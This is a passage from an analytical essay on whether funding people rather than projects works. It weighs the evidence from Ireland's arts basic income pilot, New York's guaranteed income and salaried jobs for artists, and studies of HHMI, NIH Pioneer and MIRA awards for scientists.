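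In the OpenResearch trial, gains in wellbeing faded by the second year. The Irish effects on depression and anxiety also shrank between the first two follow-up surveys, but they had roughly doubled by October 2024. This may be because the Irish payment kept relieving severe hardship. At the start, 56% of recipients were in enforced deprivation, the Irish statistical term for being unable to afford at least two of eleven basic items, such as a warm coat or adequate heating. That fell to 33% after a year and almost 30% after two. The control group's rate fell only from 57% to 50%, and the rate for the general population was 15.7% in 2024.

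### Which way the errors could run

Of the people offered a place in the control group, 408 (about 29%) declined, compared with 27 (about 1%) of those offered the payment. Officials replaced those who declined through further random draws, but the people who agreed to be controls were no longer a random sample. They tended to earn more than the recipients, both from art and from other work.

If the control group was better off, a simple comparison at the end of the pilot would make the payment look less effective than it was. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap of this kind, but not a difference in trend. If many artists in the control group were having an unusually good year in 2022, some of their later decline would wrongly count as an effect of the payment. On the other hand, artists who were close to giving up may have been the most likely to refuse a place in the control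 group. The remaining controls would then be unusually committed, and the figures would understate how many people the payment kept in the arts.

The timing of the first survey probably led it to understate the effect. Participants filled it in from mid-October 2022, when they already knew which group they were in and the first payments, backdated to August, were going out. Recipients may already have been feeling better or have dropped some of their other work. If so, the starting figures include some of the payment's effect. Consistent with this, recipients were already 6 points less likely than controls to report depression in that survey, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. On the other hand, recipients who wanted to show progress might have described their starting point as worse than it was, which would exaggerate the effect.

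A rough check is to compare the two groups after a year, ignoring the first survey. The gap in creative time falls from 7.8 hours to 5.7, and the gap in finished works from 3.6 to 2.2. The gap in depression doubles from 6 points to 12. This comparison is also flawed, because the controls were better off to begin with, but it suggests that the extra time on art is not just a product of the statistical method.

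All the results on time and wellbeing are self-reported. Few people can accurately remember how many hours a week they spent on research over six months. Random mistakes would mostly make the estimates less precise. But someone paid to be an artist may also feel that they should have been making art, and round up their hours, which would inflate the effect on creative hours.

Participants also had a motive to make the scheme look effective. Recipients might report more progress because they hoped the payments would continue, and controls might report more hardship because they could hope for a place in a permanent scheme. Both would widen the gap between the groups. Feldkircher and O'Donnell acknowledge this incentive. It may well have grown stronger as the pilot's end approached, which was also when the effects on depression and anxiety grew. The surveys cannot separate exaggeration from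 real improvement.

These biases are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If recipients had been inventing success, they would presumably also have claimed more residencies and higher commission prices, and they did not. It is fairly safe to conclude that the basic income increased creative time, but the increase could be several hours smaller than the headline figure of 11 hours.

### Works counted, quality unknown

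The evaluators counted finished works but did not judge their quality. They point out that fewer works could be a good sign, if artists were spending longer on each piece or no longer rushing out commissions for the money. We therefore can't tell from the increase of 3.9 works whether Irish art improved.

Recipients interviewed for Dagg's *Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland* (2025) thought their work had improved. Many described larger projects and more freedom to experiment and fail, and said that better materials and fewer money worries had also helped. Some turned down work to concentrate on longer projects, though parents of young children still struggled to find time because childcare was so expensive. These accounts suggest how unconditional money could lead to better work, but artists are not neutral judges of their own output, and Dagg interviewed no controls.

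The payment had no effect on commission prices or residencies, which are the closest thing to an outside judgement of the artists' work because other people decide them. Both are poor measures of quality, and a reputation can take years to build. An independent panel could have compared work from the two groups without knowing who had received the payment. This would have been difficult across so many art forms, but much more informative than a count.

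### What €1.39 for every euro means

Irish ministers have promoted the pilot by saying that society received €1.39 for every €1 of public money. The figure comes from a cost-benefit analysis by the consultancy Alma Economics, summarised in gov.ie's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. The benefits for 2023 to 2025, in 2025 prices, add up as follows.

| Benefit | € million |
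|---|---|
| Recipients' wellbeing | 79.9 |
| Value to audiences | 16.9 |
| Extra earnings from art | 21.8 |
| Lost earnings from other work | −19.2 |
| Tax on the change in earnings | 0.9 |
| Total (differs slightly because of rounding) | 100.4 |

On the other side, the pilot cost about €114 million. The analysis subtracts €36 million in tax revenue and €6.5 million saved on welfare payments, which leaves a net cost of about €72 million. Dividing the benefits by this net cost gives the published ratio:

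€100.40 million ÷ €72.04 million ≈ €1.39.

Four fifths of the benefits are improvements in the recipients' own wellbeing. If only the value to audiences counts, the ratio is much lower:

€16.95 million ÷ €72.04 million ≈ €0.24.

The €1.39 mostly reflects the gain in wellbeing from giving money to people who are short of it. A government has good reason to count that gain, particularly when many of its citizens can't afford to heat their homes, but a funder that gives money to get research done would care more about the 24 cents.

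The wellbeing estimate, about €13,300 per recipient per year, is also less reliable than a figure for tax revenue, because it depends on how people described their feelings and on the monetary value the analysts assigned to feeling better. At half that value, the pilot would have produced only 84 cents of benefit for each euro it cost.

The value to audiences is uncertain too. Alma Economics based its estimate on what people are willing to pay to take part in cultural activities, and covered only three years. A novel that a recipient began in 2024 might be read mostly in the 2030s, which the estimate would miss. The 24 cents figure could therefore be too low, although audience benefits would have to be more than four times as large to cover the net cost on their own.

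Earnings added little to the total, because recipients gave up almost as much income from other jobs as they gained from art. According to the press release, arts income rose by more than €500 a month on average and other income fell by around €280. However, the yearly totals, spread over 2,000 recipients and three years, come to about €300 a month gained and €270 lost. The release does not explain the difference. On the lower figures, recipients' total earnings hardly changed. By contrast, *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2026) found that artists on a guaranteed income in New York earned less from both art and other work.

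### When the payments stopped

While the pilot was running, recipients told Dagg that they worried about it ending. Many expected to return to insecure work that would again leave them too little time and energy for art. Most had used the payment to supplement other income, often for rent and bills. Those who relied on it as their main income were still struggling to get by, and presumably had the least to fall back on when it ended.

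The lottery also strained relationships among artists. Some recipients felt guilty about colleagues who had missed out, and many told only close friends and family that they were receiving the money.

The government had planned to stop the payments in 2025 but extended them to February 2026. No one has yet published results on what happened afterwards, which would be the most useful evidence for a funder offering a temporary stipend. Baker (2026), in *Update on Ireland’s Basic Income for the Arts*, reported on December 4 that the final report was still to come. Recipients may have kept up their longer creative hours by using new skills, equipment and contacts, or they may have gone straight back to their old jobs. In Germany, the gains in wellbeing lasted for eighteen months after the final payment, but nearly all the recipients there had jobs throughout.

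A follow-up survey could still compare the two Irish groups. The results would be harder to interpret if many former controls won places in the government's new scheme, because they would then receive the payment the researchers wanted to study.

### The scheme that replaced it

In October 2025 the government announced that the basic income would become permanent, with a permanent budget but temporary payments to each artist. Under the 2026–2029 scheme, 2,000 artists chosen at random will receive €325 a week for three years, and then a different 2,000 will replace them. An artist can therefore receive the money for at most three years in any six. Baker, who writes for a network that campaigns for basic income, complains that the new scheme is more bureaucratic than the pilot and just as temporary for its recipients.

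In a public consultation with about 17,000 responses, 97% wanted the scheme to become permanent, but only 14% preferred to keep selecting artists by lottery. Selection by economic need was preferred by 47%, and selection by track record or merit by 37.5%, as RTÉ's *How Basic Income for the Arts scheme is a win for all* reports.

Selection by lottery has still been slow, because officials have to decide who may enter. More than 10,000 people had applied when applications closed on May 12, 2026. *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a 'shambles'* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that 780 heard in mid-October that they had a place, and another 450 heard in November. By early December the total had reached 1,247. Of the 166 applicants who had appealed after officials ruled them ineligible, 150 had lost and 16 were still waiting. The government will fill the remaining places after it settles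 the appeals, so some artists will wait until 2027, according to *Some artists will wait until 2027 for basic income funding* (The Irish Times, 2026). Rejected applicants complained that the process lacked transparency, and others told campaigners that the entry conditions were stricter than in the pilot.

The new scheme also gives artists less privacy. The pilot kept participants anonymous so that nobody would treat them differently when they competed for jobs or grants. *Artists fear data protection risk due to new rules* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that new EU rules will make recipients' personal public service numbers, which Irish people use for tax and welfare, publicly available. If other funders can identify recipients, they may decide that those artists need less help, and the basic income could start to replace project grants, which it did not do during the pilot.

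The government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments in 2027, as Casey (2026) reports in *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*. Sanders and Piggott warn that a permanent scheme could lead more people to become artists, and that the payment might then affect recipients differently. Applications have risen only modestly so far, from just over 9,000 for the pilot to just over 10,000.

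## Why did artists in New York do more art and earn less?

Irish artists used much of the time their basic income gave them to make more art, while recipients in the OpenResearch trial mostly took more leisure. Long before either experiment, the economist David Throsby proposed an explanation for the artists' behaviour in *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* (1994). He started from the standard theory of labour supply, in which people work only to earn money and would rather work less. Many artists don't fit this theory, because they spend long hours on badly paid art when other work pays better. Throsby's model therefore counts the satisfaction of making art as well as the pay. Researchers later had a chance to test the model when artists in New York received a guaranteed income.

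### An artist with two jobs

In the model, an artist divides a fixed number of working hours between art and other work, choosing the split that maximises

U(C, A), subject to C = aA + b(T − A) + S and C ≥ M.

*U* is the artist's wellbeing, which rises with weekly spending (*C*) and weekly hours of art (*A*). Art pays *a* dollars an hour and other work pays *b*, which is usually more. *T* is total working hours, *S* is unearned income such as a stipend, and *M* is the least the artist can live on.

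Throsby proposed a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, artists want as much time for art as possible and do just enough other work to reach M. Rengers and Madden, in *Living Art* (2000), derive the solution for an artist who does both kinds of work. With a stipend added, it becomes:

Hours of other work = (M − S − aT) ÷ (b − a).

Suppose an artist works 45 hours a week, earns $10 an hour from art and $25 from other work, and needs $800 a week. Art alone would bring in $450, leaving a shortfall of $350. Each hour moved from art to other work adds $15, so the artist must do about 23 hours of other work and has about 22 left for art. A stipend of $1,000 a month is worth about $231 a week and cuts the shortfall to $119. The artist then needs only about 8 hours of other work and can spend 37 on art. The artist still needs only $800 a week, so earnings fall by the full value of the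 stipend.

The strong version also implies that artists would do less outside work if it paid more. If the other job paid $30 an hour, the artist could cover the original shortfall in 17.5 hours instead of 23, and would do more art. In the weak version, artists enjoy making art but also want to live better. They would spend part of a stipend on living better, and might do more outside work if it paid more.

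*The Time Allocation and Earnings of Artists* (Robinson and Montgomery, 2000) compared the two versions using a survey of American artists about their work in 1988. The analysis covered 1,218 artists who did both art and other work. On average, they earned $5.66 an hour from art and $17.38 from other work, and spent about 25 hours a week on each. Those whose other work paid 10% more did 3.3% less art, which supports the weak version. Artists with health insurance through a partner did 15% more art and 26% less other work, as expected if a partner's income acts like a stipend. However, the survey compared different people at one time, and artists with insured partners may differ from other artists in many ways.

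Artists' day jobs pay for a lot of art, whichever version is right. Rengers and Madden suggest that earnings from these jobs may be the largest single subsidy to the arts, ahead of money from governments and foundations.

### The New York experiment

Three foundations, led by the Mellon Foundation, funded Creatives Rebuild New York, a $125 million programme set up in response to the pandemic. From mid-2022 it paid 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months. Applicants had to live in New York State and have a household income below a local estimate of the cost of basic needs. Reviewers checked that the people selected were artists, in a broad sense that included storytellers and keepers of cultural traditions, but did not judge the quality of their work.

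The programme received 22,620 applications and chose recipients by a lottery that gave some artists several entries, including disabled people, caregivers and people of colour. In *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model*, Douglas Noonan and Joanna Woronkowicz of Indiana University compared recipients with a control group of unsuccessful applicants. They surveyed recipients in the final month of their payments and the control group at around the same time.

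The survey separated art from arts-related work, such as teaching music, and from other work, such as a job in a shop. Time spent on art counted even if it was unpaid. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published test statistics.

| | Control group average | Effect of the payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours of art | 19.4 | +3.9 | +2.5 to +5.2 |
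| Weekly hours of arts-related work | 9.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 to +1.5 |
| Weekly hours of other work | 15.3 | −2.4 | −3.6 to −1.2 |
| Yearly earnings from art | $22,800 | −$7,300 | −$27,000 to +$12,400 |
| Yearly earnings from arts-related work | $8,200 | −$600 | −$2,300 to +$1,100 |
| Yearly earnings from other work | $13,800 | −$3,700 | −$6,300 to −$1,000 |
| Total yearly earnings | $44,800 | −$11,600 | −$32,400 to +$9,200 |

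Recipients did more art and less other work, as both versions of the model predict. In total, they worked about 2 hours a week more than the control group. The model can't explain that increase because it holds total hours fixed, but the result counts against the idea that artists would use the money mainly to work less.

The programme spent about $59 per extra hour of art, compared with roughly €30 in Ireland, though the money had other benefits in both places.

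### Why recipients kept their other jobs

The artist in the worked example gives up about 15 hours of other work a week, but recipients in New York gave up only 2.4. One reason is that many of them had little other work to give up. The control group averaged 15 hours of other work a week, compared with 23 in the example, and 28% had done none in the past year.

Many recipients also needed the money for other things. About 92% of applicants said they had no financial safety net, such as savings or family who could help. Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Guaranteed Income Can Support the Arts and Ourselves*, an account from inside the programme, describes recipients using the money to pay bills, reduce debt, build savings and care for relatives. One dancer had expected to spend it on art but used it to visit and care for a dying mother.

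In the model's terms, these recipients raised their spending instead of holding it at a fixed minimum. If the artist in the example swapped 2.4 hours of other work for art, they would lose $36 a week in earnings, or about 16% of the stipend, and could spend the other $195 on something else. The small shift therefore fits the weak version of the model much better than the strong one.

The payments' short duration probably mattered too. An artist who gives up a steady job for 18 months of support may struggle to get it back, and many employers won't let staff cut their week by a few hours. Noonan and Woronkowicz suggest that recipients may have treated the money as a temporary buffer. They add that for artists who were ill, caring for others or at risk because of their immigration status, extra hours of art might mean they could keep working at all.

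### The fall in earnings

The estimated fall in total earnings, $11,600 a year, is close to the $12,000 a year that recipients were getting. This is what the strong version predicts, and Noonan and Woronkowicz interpret it as artists reducing their earnings while keeping their net income about the same. But the change in hours is far too small to explain such a loss. If it came entirely from doing 2.4 fewer hours of other work a week, that work must have paid

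$11,600 ÷ (2.4 × 52) ≈ $93 an hour.

The control group earned about $17 an hour from other work. Recipients also did more art, which should have brought in more money, if anything.

Most of the estimated fall, about $7,300, is in income from art. Noonan and Woronkowicz suggest that recipients may have chosen work that meant more to them but sold less well. This is plausible, but the earnings data are too noisy to show whether it happened. The average artist in the study reported about $20,800 a year from art, with a standard deviation of $586,000, so a few enormous values must have had a large influence.

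Some of those values may be mistakes. Artists could report their earnings by the week, month or year, and the researchers suspect that some chose the wrong period. If an artist earned $20,000 in a year but reported it as weekly pay, the data would show annual earnings of $1.04 million. Before any weighting, that error would raise the average for the 4,384 controls by about $230. Around thirty such errors among controls, and none among recipients, would produce the entire $7,300 gap.

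Noonan and Woronkowicz also tried limiting the extreme values, which cut the standard deviation for art earnings to about $23,500. They report that this did not change the direction or statistical significance of their main findings. The fall in total earnings was not significant to begin with, so this check does not make the fall more certain.

The control group may also have included some people who earned too much to qualify. The programme checked eligibility only after the lottery picked someone, and just under 8% of those it checked failed. Some controls would presumably have failed too, and any with high incomes would make recipients' earnings look low by comparison.

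In *We studied what happened when financially struggling artists received $1,000 a month* (2026), Woronkowicz and Noonan are more cautious than in their technical paper, and write that they can't confidently say the programme reduced total earnings by $11,600. There is much stronger evidence that earnings from other work fell, by about $3,700 a year or 31 cents per dollar of stipend. That implies the lost hours paid about $30 each, which is still high, but the margin of error includes $17.

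The artists earned less from their other jobs, but nobody knows whether they earned less overall. The 31-cent figure covers only one kind of work, so it doesn't show that artists respond more strongly to cash than recipients in the OpenResearch trial, whose own incomes fell by 16 cents per dollar.

### Missing answers and missing controls

The lottery made the two groups comparable once the researchers had adjusted for applicants' different odds of winning, but many people did not answer the survey. The response rate was 55.8% among recipients and 23.3% in the control group. Noonan and Woronkowicz therefore gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people who had not replied in age, race, type of art, receipt of public benefits and other details from the application forms. After weighting, the groups looked similar on these characteristics.

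Weighting can't correct for differences that the forms didn't record. An artist who lost the lottery and then took a full-time office job might see little reason to answer a survey about art. If many controls like this didn't reply, those who did would be unusually active artists, and the study would understate the effect on art hours. But recipients, like those in Ireland, may have exaggerated their hours, a risk the researchers acknowledge. They compared the groups' hours only near the end of the payments, so they couldn't check whether one group had already been doing more art before the payments began.

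Woronkowicz and Noonan surveyed recipients again three months after the payments ended, and 944 replied. They did not survey the control group again, so the study did not test whether the effects lasted, which they describe as an open question. They also disclose that Creatives Rebuild New York had paid them for an independent evaluation of the programme.

### Motivation and finances

Stephen Roll and colleagues studied the same guaranteed income separately, using surveys and payment-card records. *Guaranteed income improved artists' finances, innovation*, from the Brown School at Washington University in St. Louis, reports that recipients had less debt and financial stress, better mental health and more motivation to make art. They were also more satisfied with the quality and impact of their work, which, as in Ireland, they judged themselves.

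Other summaries of the programme's research also report less hardship. NASAA, the association of American state arts agencies, reports a 19% reduction in food insecurity. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that feelings of depression or hopelessness were 39% less common among recipients than among artists who did not get the payments.

Roll and colleagues found no reduction in income from other sources, which is hard to reconcile with the $3,700 fall in earnings from other work. The two studies may differ because of how they measured income, since card records and survey answers can miss different earnings. Roll and colleagues' data may also have been unable to detect a fall of that size. Both studies found that artists had more time for art, but they drew on the same programme, so they aren't independent replications.

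### Salaried jobs for artists

Creatives Rebuild New York also ran an Artist Employment Program, which paid 307 artists a salary of $65,000 a year, plus benefits such as health insurance, from July 2022 to July 2024. The artists worked with 126 community organisations, which received $25,000 to $100,000 a year to support them. *The Impact of Stable Employment in the Arts* (Figueroa, Aramendi and Westphal, 2025) evaluated the programme through surveys and interviews.

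Artists and organisations applied together. Peer reviewers considered about 1,800 eligible applications and put 167 through to a second round, from which the funder chose 98 partnerships. Unlike a conventional project grant, however, the programme did not demand specific results or reports. A typical artist spent two or three days a week on art for the organisation, one day on its other work, and the rest on their own art. Some hardly worked for their organisation, while others worked more than 40 hours a week for it and had little time for anything else.

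Of the artists who answered the survey, about 75% said they had enough time or more than enough for their own art, 86% said the salary covered their basic needs, and 91% said it made them feel financially secure. Fewer reported better health (40%), and 9% reported worse health. Thirty percent lost public health benefits because of the programme, so their net gain was smaller than the salary.

The jobs also gave artists colleagues, which a monthly payment doesn't do. About 64% made meaningful connections with other artists at their partner organisation. In interviews, these contacts seemed to matter most to younger artists, some of whom had never met other artists professionally before. One had not felt able to call themselves an artist until they joined.

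Some partnerships also had problems. Relations with the partner organisation improved for 57% of artists but got worse for 24%. Among the organisations, 39% reported scheduling conflicts and 36% had disagreements over what the artist was supposed to do. The funder at first let each partnership set its own terms, but after early disputes it required a shared written agreement. Artists could also move to another organisation without losing their place in the programme.

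When the salaries ended, most of the artists in the evaluation went back to contract work. BK Reader's *Artist Employment Program Put to the Test in NYC* reports that some organisations hired their artists full-time, but most partnerships could not afford to continue as before. In the survey, 79% of artists predicted that they would be likely or very likely to be working as artists a year later. Figueroa and colleagues had no control group to show how many would have stayed artists without the programme. Only 46% of the artists responded, and those who had done well may have been more willing to reply.

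The jobs cost far more per person than the guaranteed income. River Journal reports funding of $49.9 million for salaries and benefits and $11.7 million for the organisations, or about $200,000 per artist over two years. Each recipient of the guaranteed income got $18,000 over 18 months. Before administrative costs, the funder could have given 11 artists the guaranteed income for the price of one job.

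Comparing the results of the two programmes would not show whether artists do better with a job or a stipend, even though the same funder ran both in the same state at almost the same time. The funder gave the guaranteed income by lottery to people in financial need. It gave the jobs to artists who had found a partner organisation and impressed a panel of reviewers, and about 80% of those in the evaluation already knew their partner from earlier work. These artists might have done well with any kind of support. They also received more than five times as much money a year, so even a comparison between similar artists would mix the effect of having a job with that of being paid more. To separate the two effects, the funder would have had to use a lottery to decide which applicants from the same pool were offered a job and which an unconditional stipend, at the same pay.

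## Do scientists do better work when the funder backs the person?

The Irish evaluators could count the works that artists finished but could not judge how good they were. In science, citations give a rough measure of quality, because scientists choose which papers to cite. Economists have used them to compare researchers on person-based awards with similar researchers on project grants. In the best-known comparison, of American biomedical scientists, those on person-based awards produced many more highly cited papers. But the awards also brought extra money and prestige, and the winners may have been more successful even without them.

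### Why a researcher might avoid a promising idea

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives a theoretical reason to expect that freedom helps. Most economic models of pay deal with how to stop people shirking. Manso added the problem of getting them to try something new. In each of the model's two periods, a worker can shirk, use a familiar method or explore a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is better than the familiar one.

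Suppose a researcher has time for two projects, one after the other. The familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method is, at even odds, either useless or successful 80% of the time, so a first attempt with it has a 40% chance of success. If it succeeds, the researcher knows that the method works and uses it again. If it fails, the method is probably useless, and the researcher goes back to the familiar one. The expected number of successes is:

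Familiar method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

New method first: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

Exploring is slightly better, because what the researcher learns in the first period pays off in the second. Now suppose the funder stops paying after a first failure:

Familiar method first: 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

New method first: 0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.72

The researcher now does better by playing safe, although the methods haven't changed. With these numbers, a new method is worth trying if its first attempt has at least a 38.5% chance of success, but the threat of losing funding raises that minimum to 41.7%. A longer horizon lowers it. With three periods and no threat, exploring yields 1.64 successes, compared with 1.50 for playing safe.

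Manso concludes that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate or even reward early failure, pay well for later success, commit for a long time, and give timely feedback. An unconditional stipend protects a researcher who fails, but it provides no feedback and rewards success only if good work leads to a job or another grant. In Manso's model, the threat of losing money is also useful because it discourages shirking.

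Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated business and had to find the best location for it. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 60% of those on a fixed wage found it, compared with 40% of those who received a share of all their profits. A third group, who received a share of profits only from the second half of the experiment, explored more and did better than both. Of the three schemes, the fixed wage is the closest to a stipend.

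Real project grants can create the same temptation to play safe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, spends about half its grant money on a project grant called the R01. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for one in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammals' cells, had almost no chance of working. They advised him to drop it, but he put nearly all his effort into it, knowing that the funding would probably end if he had no strong results in time. The method worked, the NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel prize for the research in 2007.

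Capecchi was able to ignore the plan agreed in his grant, so project grants can be freer in practice than on paper. But we seldom hear from scientists who took the same risk and failed. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) looked for them in the NIH's records. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the scientist's earlier work and how much it stood out from the rest of the field. Among more than 100,000 R01 grants from 1980 to 2015, the NIH renewed the riskier ones markedly less often on all four measures. The gap was larger for new investigators than for established ones. Project funders do seem to penalize risk, as the theory assumes.

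### The Howard Hughes study

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds individual biomedical scientists rather than specific projects. Applicants submit a CV and a broad summary of their research, and can change direction once appointed. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

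HHMI had not chosen its investigators by lottery, so the economists adjusted for differences between the groups with a method called propensity-score weighting. They estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from details such as gender, degree, career age, previous NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators. Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' work had changed. Their main estimates were:

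| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | +96% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work | +35% |
| Topics | More novel keywords, and more change from earlier keywords |
| Readership | Citations from a wider range of journals |

Manso's theory predicts that scientists who use their freedom to take bigger risks will have more hits and more flops, as the HHMI investigators did. The increase in flops also seems to count against the idea that HHMI simply picked the best people, since better scientists should have fewer flops. But the investigators' total output rose by 39% and their flops by 35%, so if both estimates are right, flops made up about the same share of their work as before (1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97). A scientist who became more productive without taking more risks could show the same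 pattern.

Some of the results also depend on the statistical method. The science-policy blog Nintil points out that a simpler version of difference-in-differences gives a 43% increase in top papers instead of 96%. The economists acknowledged that the method behind the larger figure was more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointments. The evidence on novelty is even weaker. By one measure, the investigators' keywords were only about ten days (0.027 years) newer, and the simpler method showed no significant difference.

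### Were the winners already better?

Before their appointments, the HHMI investigators had published 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, on average. The weighting adjusted for that gap, but HHMI's judges knew more about the candidates than the data recorded, because they interviewed them and could read their papers and hear about their next ideas. If the judges were good at spotting scientists who were about to do great work, the study's estimate of the award's effect would include some work those scientists would have done anyway.

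Nintil notes that the economists' model explained only 16% of the variation in who received an appointment. It suspects that much of the rest reflected the judges' insight, which would bias the comparison, whereas luck would have made it more like a lottery. Some prize winners may also have matched the HHMI investigators on paper only because of a few lucky years. Their results would then have fallen back towards their usual level, and the prize winners' output of top papers did decline.

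Azoulay and his co-authors had several replies to the worry about selection. Before the appointments, the two groups were well matched on the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them. Similar panels, sometimes with the same members, chose the prize winners and the HHMI investigators. Universities nominated the candidates, so adventurous scientists could not nominate themselves. Nintil answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated scientists who fit.

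The match on novelty is fairly good evidence against the claim that HHMI picked people who were already more adventurous, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it picked people who were about to become more successful. The 43% estimate is safer to quote than the 96%, though even the 43% may partly reflect selection.

### Money and prestige

HHMI gives each investigator roughly $1 million a year, according to Nintil. An average R01 was worth $1.7 million over three to five years, or about $340,000 to $570,000 a year. The difference in total budgets was probably smaller, because both groups could hold several grants and the HHMI award replaced some NIH money. The investigators had received 35% more NIH funding than the prize winners before their appointments, but 18% less by the end of their careers. Still, the award was larger, longer and freer than a typical project grant. Myers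 and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that this makes it hard to credit the results to size, length or freedom alone.

Prestige may also have attracted citations. In *The HHMI Bump*, the journalist Bob Grant describes a later study, co-authored by Azoulay, of papers that 424 investigators published just before their appointments. Other scientists cited these papers 12% more than expected, although the award came too late to have improved them. The number of papers above a high citation threshold falls roughly with the square of the threshold, so a 12% boost to every paper would create about 25% more hits (1.12² ≈ 1.25). Prestige could therefore account for more than half of the 43% estimate, but only about a quarter of the 96%. These shares may be too high, since the prize winners in the comparison group also had some prestige. The boost was larger for papers in new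 areas, which would make exploration look more successful than it was.

Even if freedom caused most of the improvement, it might help an ordinary scientist less. HHMI appoints about 20 people a year from the top of their fields, and its judges look for candidates who have already had a big success without their mentors. Azoulay has said it is unclear how well the model would scale.

### Freedom with a review at the end

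HHMI reviewed its investigators after five years (now seven) and could end their support. The first review was lenient, and the judges wanted to see that investigators had started uncertain new projects. The second depended much more on results. More than 80% of investigators were renewed, and the rest received two more years of money while they looked for other funding. The median investigator kept the award for 16 years. Investigators had to spend at least 75% of their time on research.

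HHMI's terms are close to Manso's ideal contract, with patience at first and a large reward for later success. Both groups in the study had to answer to a funder, though on different timetables, so the results are evidence for autonomy with accountability. They don't show what the same scientists would have done with unconditional money. Nintil suggests that the nearest thing to unconditional support was private wealth, as with Alfred Loomis, who made a fortune on Wall Street and spent it on one of the best-equipped laboratories in America.

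A six-month stipend for a newcomer is very different from this model, even though both "fund people, not projects." The newcomer has more freedom than an HHMI investigator but almost no time to recover from a failure. If the next funder judges them on what they achieved in those six months, they face the same pressure to choose safe work as the researcher in the worked example.

### The NIH tries it too

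In 2004 the NIH began its own award for exceptional scientists with bold ideas, the Director's Pioneer Award, which pays around $700,000 a year for up to five years. Nintil summarises an evaluation of the first 35 winners, in which 94 experts rated papers by the winners and several comparison groups without relying on citation counts. The experts rated the winners' work well above that of matched scientists with R01s. HHMI investigators, who were funded for longer, scored slightly higher than the Pioneers.

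The Pioneers looked less impressive per dollar, since the NIH could have expected about twice as many papers, and usually more total citations, from spending the same money on randomly chosen R01s. The case for the award therefore depends on how much more a funder values a few outstanding papers than many decent ones. Selection is again a problem, because the finalists who narrowly missed the award had slightly weaker records than the winners. In an earlier round of interviews, 7 of 21 Pioneers said they had changed their research plans and 6 said their project had failed.

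Among rejected applicants, 80% still pursued at least part of their proposed project, either with other grants or without funding, and 24% pursued all of it.

The NIH also employs scientists in its own laboratories, with long-term funding and considerable freedom. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* compared 1,594 of these internal projects with 97,054 external ones from 2009 to 2019. Per dollar, the external projects produced more papers and citations, while the internal ones had more influence on later clinical studies. The internal scientists work for an agency with a medical mission, so their clinical influence may reflect the agency's priorities more than their freedom.

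### A larger test

The NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) has extended person-based funding far beyond a small elite. Its Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) supports a laboratory's whole research programme for about five years. Genes to Genomes' *Mixed feelings about MIRA* explains that applicants don't have to list specific aims, and reviewers focus on the scientist's promise and past work. In return, holders give up most other NIGMS funding and, according to NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* (2022), must devote 51% of their research effort to the award.

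MIRA holders have had much more secure funding than scientists on project grants. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reports that 86% of those who applied for renewal in 2021 succeeded, compared with 45% of R01 holders. Among scientists renewing a first award from early in their careers, the rates were 72% and 33%. The overall comparison is biased toward MIRA because the established scientists in its first two rounds already had two R01s or one large one. Higher renewal rates also don't show that the research was better.

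Some scientists accepted less money in return for more security. Those who switched to MIRA from R01s worth at least $400,000 a year took a median budget cut of 11%, while those with less than $200,000 a year gained 28%.

The first evidence on output comes from NIGMS, which compared MIRA holders with matched R01 holders. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reports that established MIRA holders published significantly more papers a year and applied for fewer grants elsewhere in the NIH. Early-career scientists from MIRA's first rounds also published more than their R01 counterparts, but those from later rounds did not, perhaps because they had less time.

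Bigger budgets could explain part of this. The median MIRA for an early-career scientist was $250,000 a year, 19% more than the median R01 of $210,000. A count of papers is also a poor measure of whether the scientists took more risks, which is the main argument for giving them freedom. A slower, more ambitious project might reduce the count at first.

*Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* (Randolph, 2026) reports that by 2025 more than 70% of scientists with major NIGMS research grants held a MIRA, and that MIRAs made up more than 95% of new early-career awards. NIGMS planned to publish a fuller report on its results later in 2026. The programme's growth shows that a public funder can run person-based awards on a large scale, but it also leaves few newcomers on project grants for comparison. NIGMS could have learned much more by assigning the two kinds of award by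 lottery while it was expanding MIRA.

Canada's main health research funder used to spend about a sixth of its budget on seven-year awards for scientists' whole programmes, but decided to end them because of inequalities between men and women, fields and institutions. Nintil found no analysis of whether the awards had led to better science. Person-based awards give reviewers more reason to rely on reputation, and unfair selection is a drawback even if the winners do excellent work.

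### Would longer grants make scientists bolder?

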